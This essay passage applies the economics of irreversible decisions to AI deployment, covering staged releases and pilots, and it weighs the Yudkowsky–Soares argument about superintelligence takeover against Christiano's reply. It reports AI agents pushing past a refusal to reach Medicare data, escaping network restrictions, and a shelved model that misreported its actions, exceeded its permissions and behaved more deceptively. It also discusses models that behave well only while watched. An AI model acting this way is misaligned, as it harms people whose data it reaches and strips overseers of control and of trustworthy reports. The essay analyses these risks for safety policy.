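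Australia has since moved to make companies report sooner. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in October that notifying was at their discretion, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and said it would make reporting mandatory through legislation planned for 2027. The recommendation, however, was only to "consider" mandatory reporting within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, adds that the government did not publish the review's findings, so outsiders can't yet check what the government learned about why its own systems missed the breach.

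### The value of being able to stop

Two papers from 1974 explain why people should be more reluctant to take a step they can't reverse. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, considers whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore. Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* studies the same kind of choice. If people will learn more about the consequences later, leaving the area alone has extra value because they can still choose whether to develop it once they know more.

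Suppose an AI system designs a soil bacterium that replaces fertiliser. Soil scientists can't explain why it works so well, but they think there is a 90% chance it is a genuine solution. If so, using it across the country brings a benefit of 1 a year for ten years, where 1 might stand for a billion dollars. Otherwise, it is an exploit that raises the first harvest, which is what the designers measured, but ruins the soil. Using it across the country would cause a permanent loss of 200.

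Using it everywhere now is worth

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 200 = -11$$

The government would do better to ban the bacterium, which is worth 0. But it could also try it on 1% of the farmland for a year, then extend it to the rest only if the soil stays healthy. If the pilot reveals the truth, it is worth

$$0.9 \times (0.01 + 9) - 0.1 \times 2 \approx 7.9$$

Running the pilot means giving up almost a year of benefits if the bacterium is genuine, but it cuts the loss from 200 to 2 if it isn't. The pilot would be worth running even if the bacterium had only a 20% chance of being genuine. Skipping it would make sense only if the scientists were more than 99.5% sure that the bacterium was genuine.

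When the stakes are lower, a government can easily make the mistake of comparing immediate use only with a ban. If the permanent loss were 50, immediate use would be worth 4, so the government would go ahead, even though the pilot would be worth about 8.1. Henry called the underlying result the irreversibility effect. People who replace an uncertain future with its average are too willing to do what they can't undo.

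All of this depends on the pilot being small and informative, and bacteria spread. If they can escape from the test fields and ruin the country's soil, the pilot costs as much as full use when the bacterium is an exploit:

$$0.9 \times 9.01 - 0.1 \times 200 \approx -11.9$$

The result is practically the same if the bacteria stay in the test fields but the soil looks healthy until the second year. The government sees a successful pilot, uses the bacterium everywhere and loses the 200 anyway. In both cases a ban is best, and the pilot is slightly worse than immediate use because it delays the benefits without preventing the loss.

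### When a staged release helps

In a *staged release*, a company gives a new system to a few users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Drug developers similarly test a medicine on a few dozen people before a few thousand. Whether this protects anyone depends on how often the early stage catches a bad system before it has done most of its damage. With the numbers in the soil example, a ban is better unless the pilot does this in at least 60% of the cases where the bacterium is an exploit.

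A pilot needs many tasks to have a 60% chance of catching a rare failure. Suppose an AI agent does something disastrous once in every 10,000 tasks. A pilot of 1,000 tasks has less than a 10% chance of showing the problem, and it would take about 9,200 tasks to raise that chance to 60%. A larger pilot is also more likely to cause a disaster itself. If the company then runs 100,000 tasks, it should expect about ten disasters.

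Counting users can also make a pilot seem smaller than it is. A drug given to 1% of patients can normally do about 1% of the harm it would do if everyone took it, but the Medicare breach came from a model with no public users. OpenAI has responded by blocking live internet access in the training environments concerned and giving models stored copies of web pages instead. This limits the damage a test can do as long as the barrier holds, but in a separate incident in September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

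OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff. According to Infobae, Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that live monitoring had allowed the company to notify the New South Wales government of another improper access within 48 hours. One fast report is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many breaches the monitoring misses. The company is also reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), so more old cases may come to light.

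Quick detection doesn't help if the system behaves well during the pilot. It might do so because the harmful situation hasn't come up yet, or because it can tell that people are watching and will give it more freedom later. A longer pilot helps in the first case, but in the second it may only give the system more time to manipulate the result.

The people in charge must also be willing to stop if a pilot reveals a problem. By the end of the pilot, a company may have announced a launch date, signed up customers and told investors to expect the revenue. If it would launch after anything short of a catastrophe, running the pilot is little better than launching immediately.

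### A model shelved on its test results

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back.

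Astra had also become better at finishing complex tasks. According to Digital Trends, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it is difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while still letting it push through obstacles. The Medicare agent shows why, since the obstacle it pushed through to answer its question was a refusal.

Both of Astra's faults would have made a public trial less informative. People who rely on an agent's reports will miss any harm the reports leave out, and an agent that exceeds its permissions can cause harm where nobody is checking. This is a good reason to act on test results instead of waiting to see what happens to users.

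Shelving Astra also left OpenAI free to release a later version, and the company plans to investigate what went wrong and keep refining the underlying model. If OpenAI had released Astra and then withdrawn it, the company couldn't have reversed whatever the model had done in the meantime.

Because the release was cancelled, nobody will find out how this version would have behaved in public. The tests are surrogates for real harm, and they may have been too strict. Outsiders can't judge. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, Jain said only that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, and the press reports didn't identify them. Cancelling a release also doesn't protect anyone from a model that is still in training. The Medicare breach happened at that stage, with a model OpenAI never meant to release.

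### Failures that allow no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discuss the extreme case of irreversible harm in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humanity won't be able to use trial and error to learn to control a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people at almost everything.

While an AI system is too weak to overpower humanity, people can survive its failures and correct them. At some point a system may become strong enough to overpower humanity if it tried. Everything people know about controlling AI will then come from weaker systems. If the methods that worked on those systems fail on the stronger one, nobody will be left to improve them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe. Engineers can test the parts on Earth, but they can't reproduce every condition of the flight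 or repair the probe if something breaks after launch.

In the soil example, this is a pilot that seems to go well until the bacterium is everywhere. A weak system might behave well only because misbehaving wouldn't work, and that reason disappears once the system is strong. A longer pilot doesn't help if the system stays weak throughout.

Paul Christiano answered an earlier version of the argument in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that people have to get the first critical attempt right, but thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. Weaker systems may lie, ignore instructions or exploit their rewards for the same reasons stronger ones would. Researchers can study these failures while they are still small, and can deliberately provoke more, as Farquhar and colleagues did with their camera task.

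The Medicare breach partly supports this reply. An agent kept going after a refusal, the harm was minor, and within months OpenAI had changed its training environments and Australia had begun preparing a law. But OpenAI found the warning by searching its records after another incident, and the agent apparently made no serious effort to hide what it had done. Kwon called the breaches "not super sophisticated". A more capable agent might hide its actions, and a search like OpenAI's could then find nothing.

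Whether small failures give enough warning also depends on how large the final loss could be. Suppose studying them cuts the chance of an exploit from 10% to 1%. If the possible loss is 200, using the soil bacterium immediately would then be worth 7.9 instead of −11, so it would be worth using even without a pilot. If the possible loss is 20,000, using it immediately would still be worth about −190. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with human extinction, so even if Christiano is right that early failures teach people a lot, developers would need far stronger evidence than a good record with weaker systems before taking the risk.
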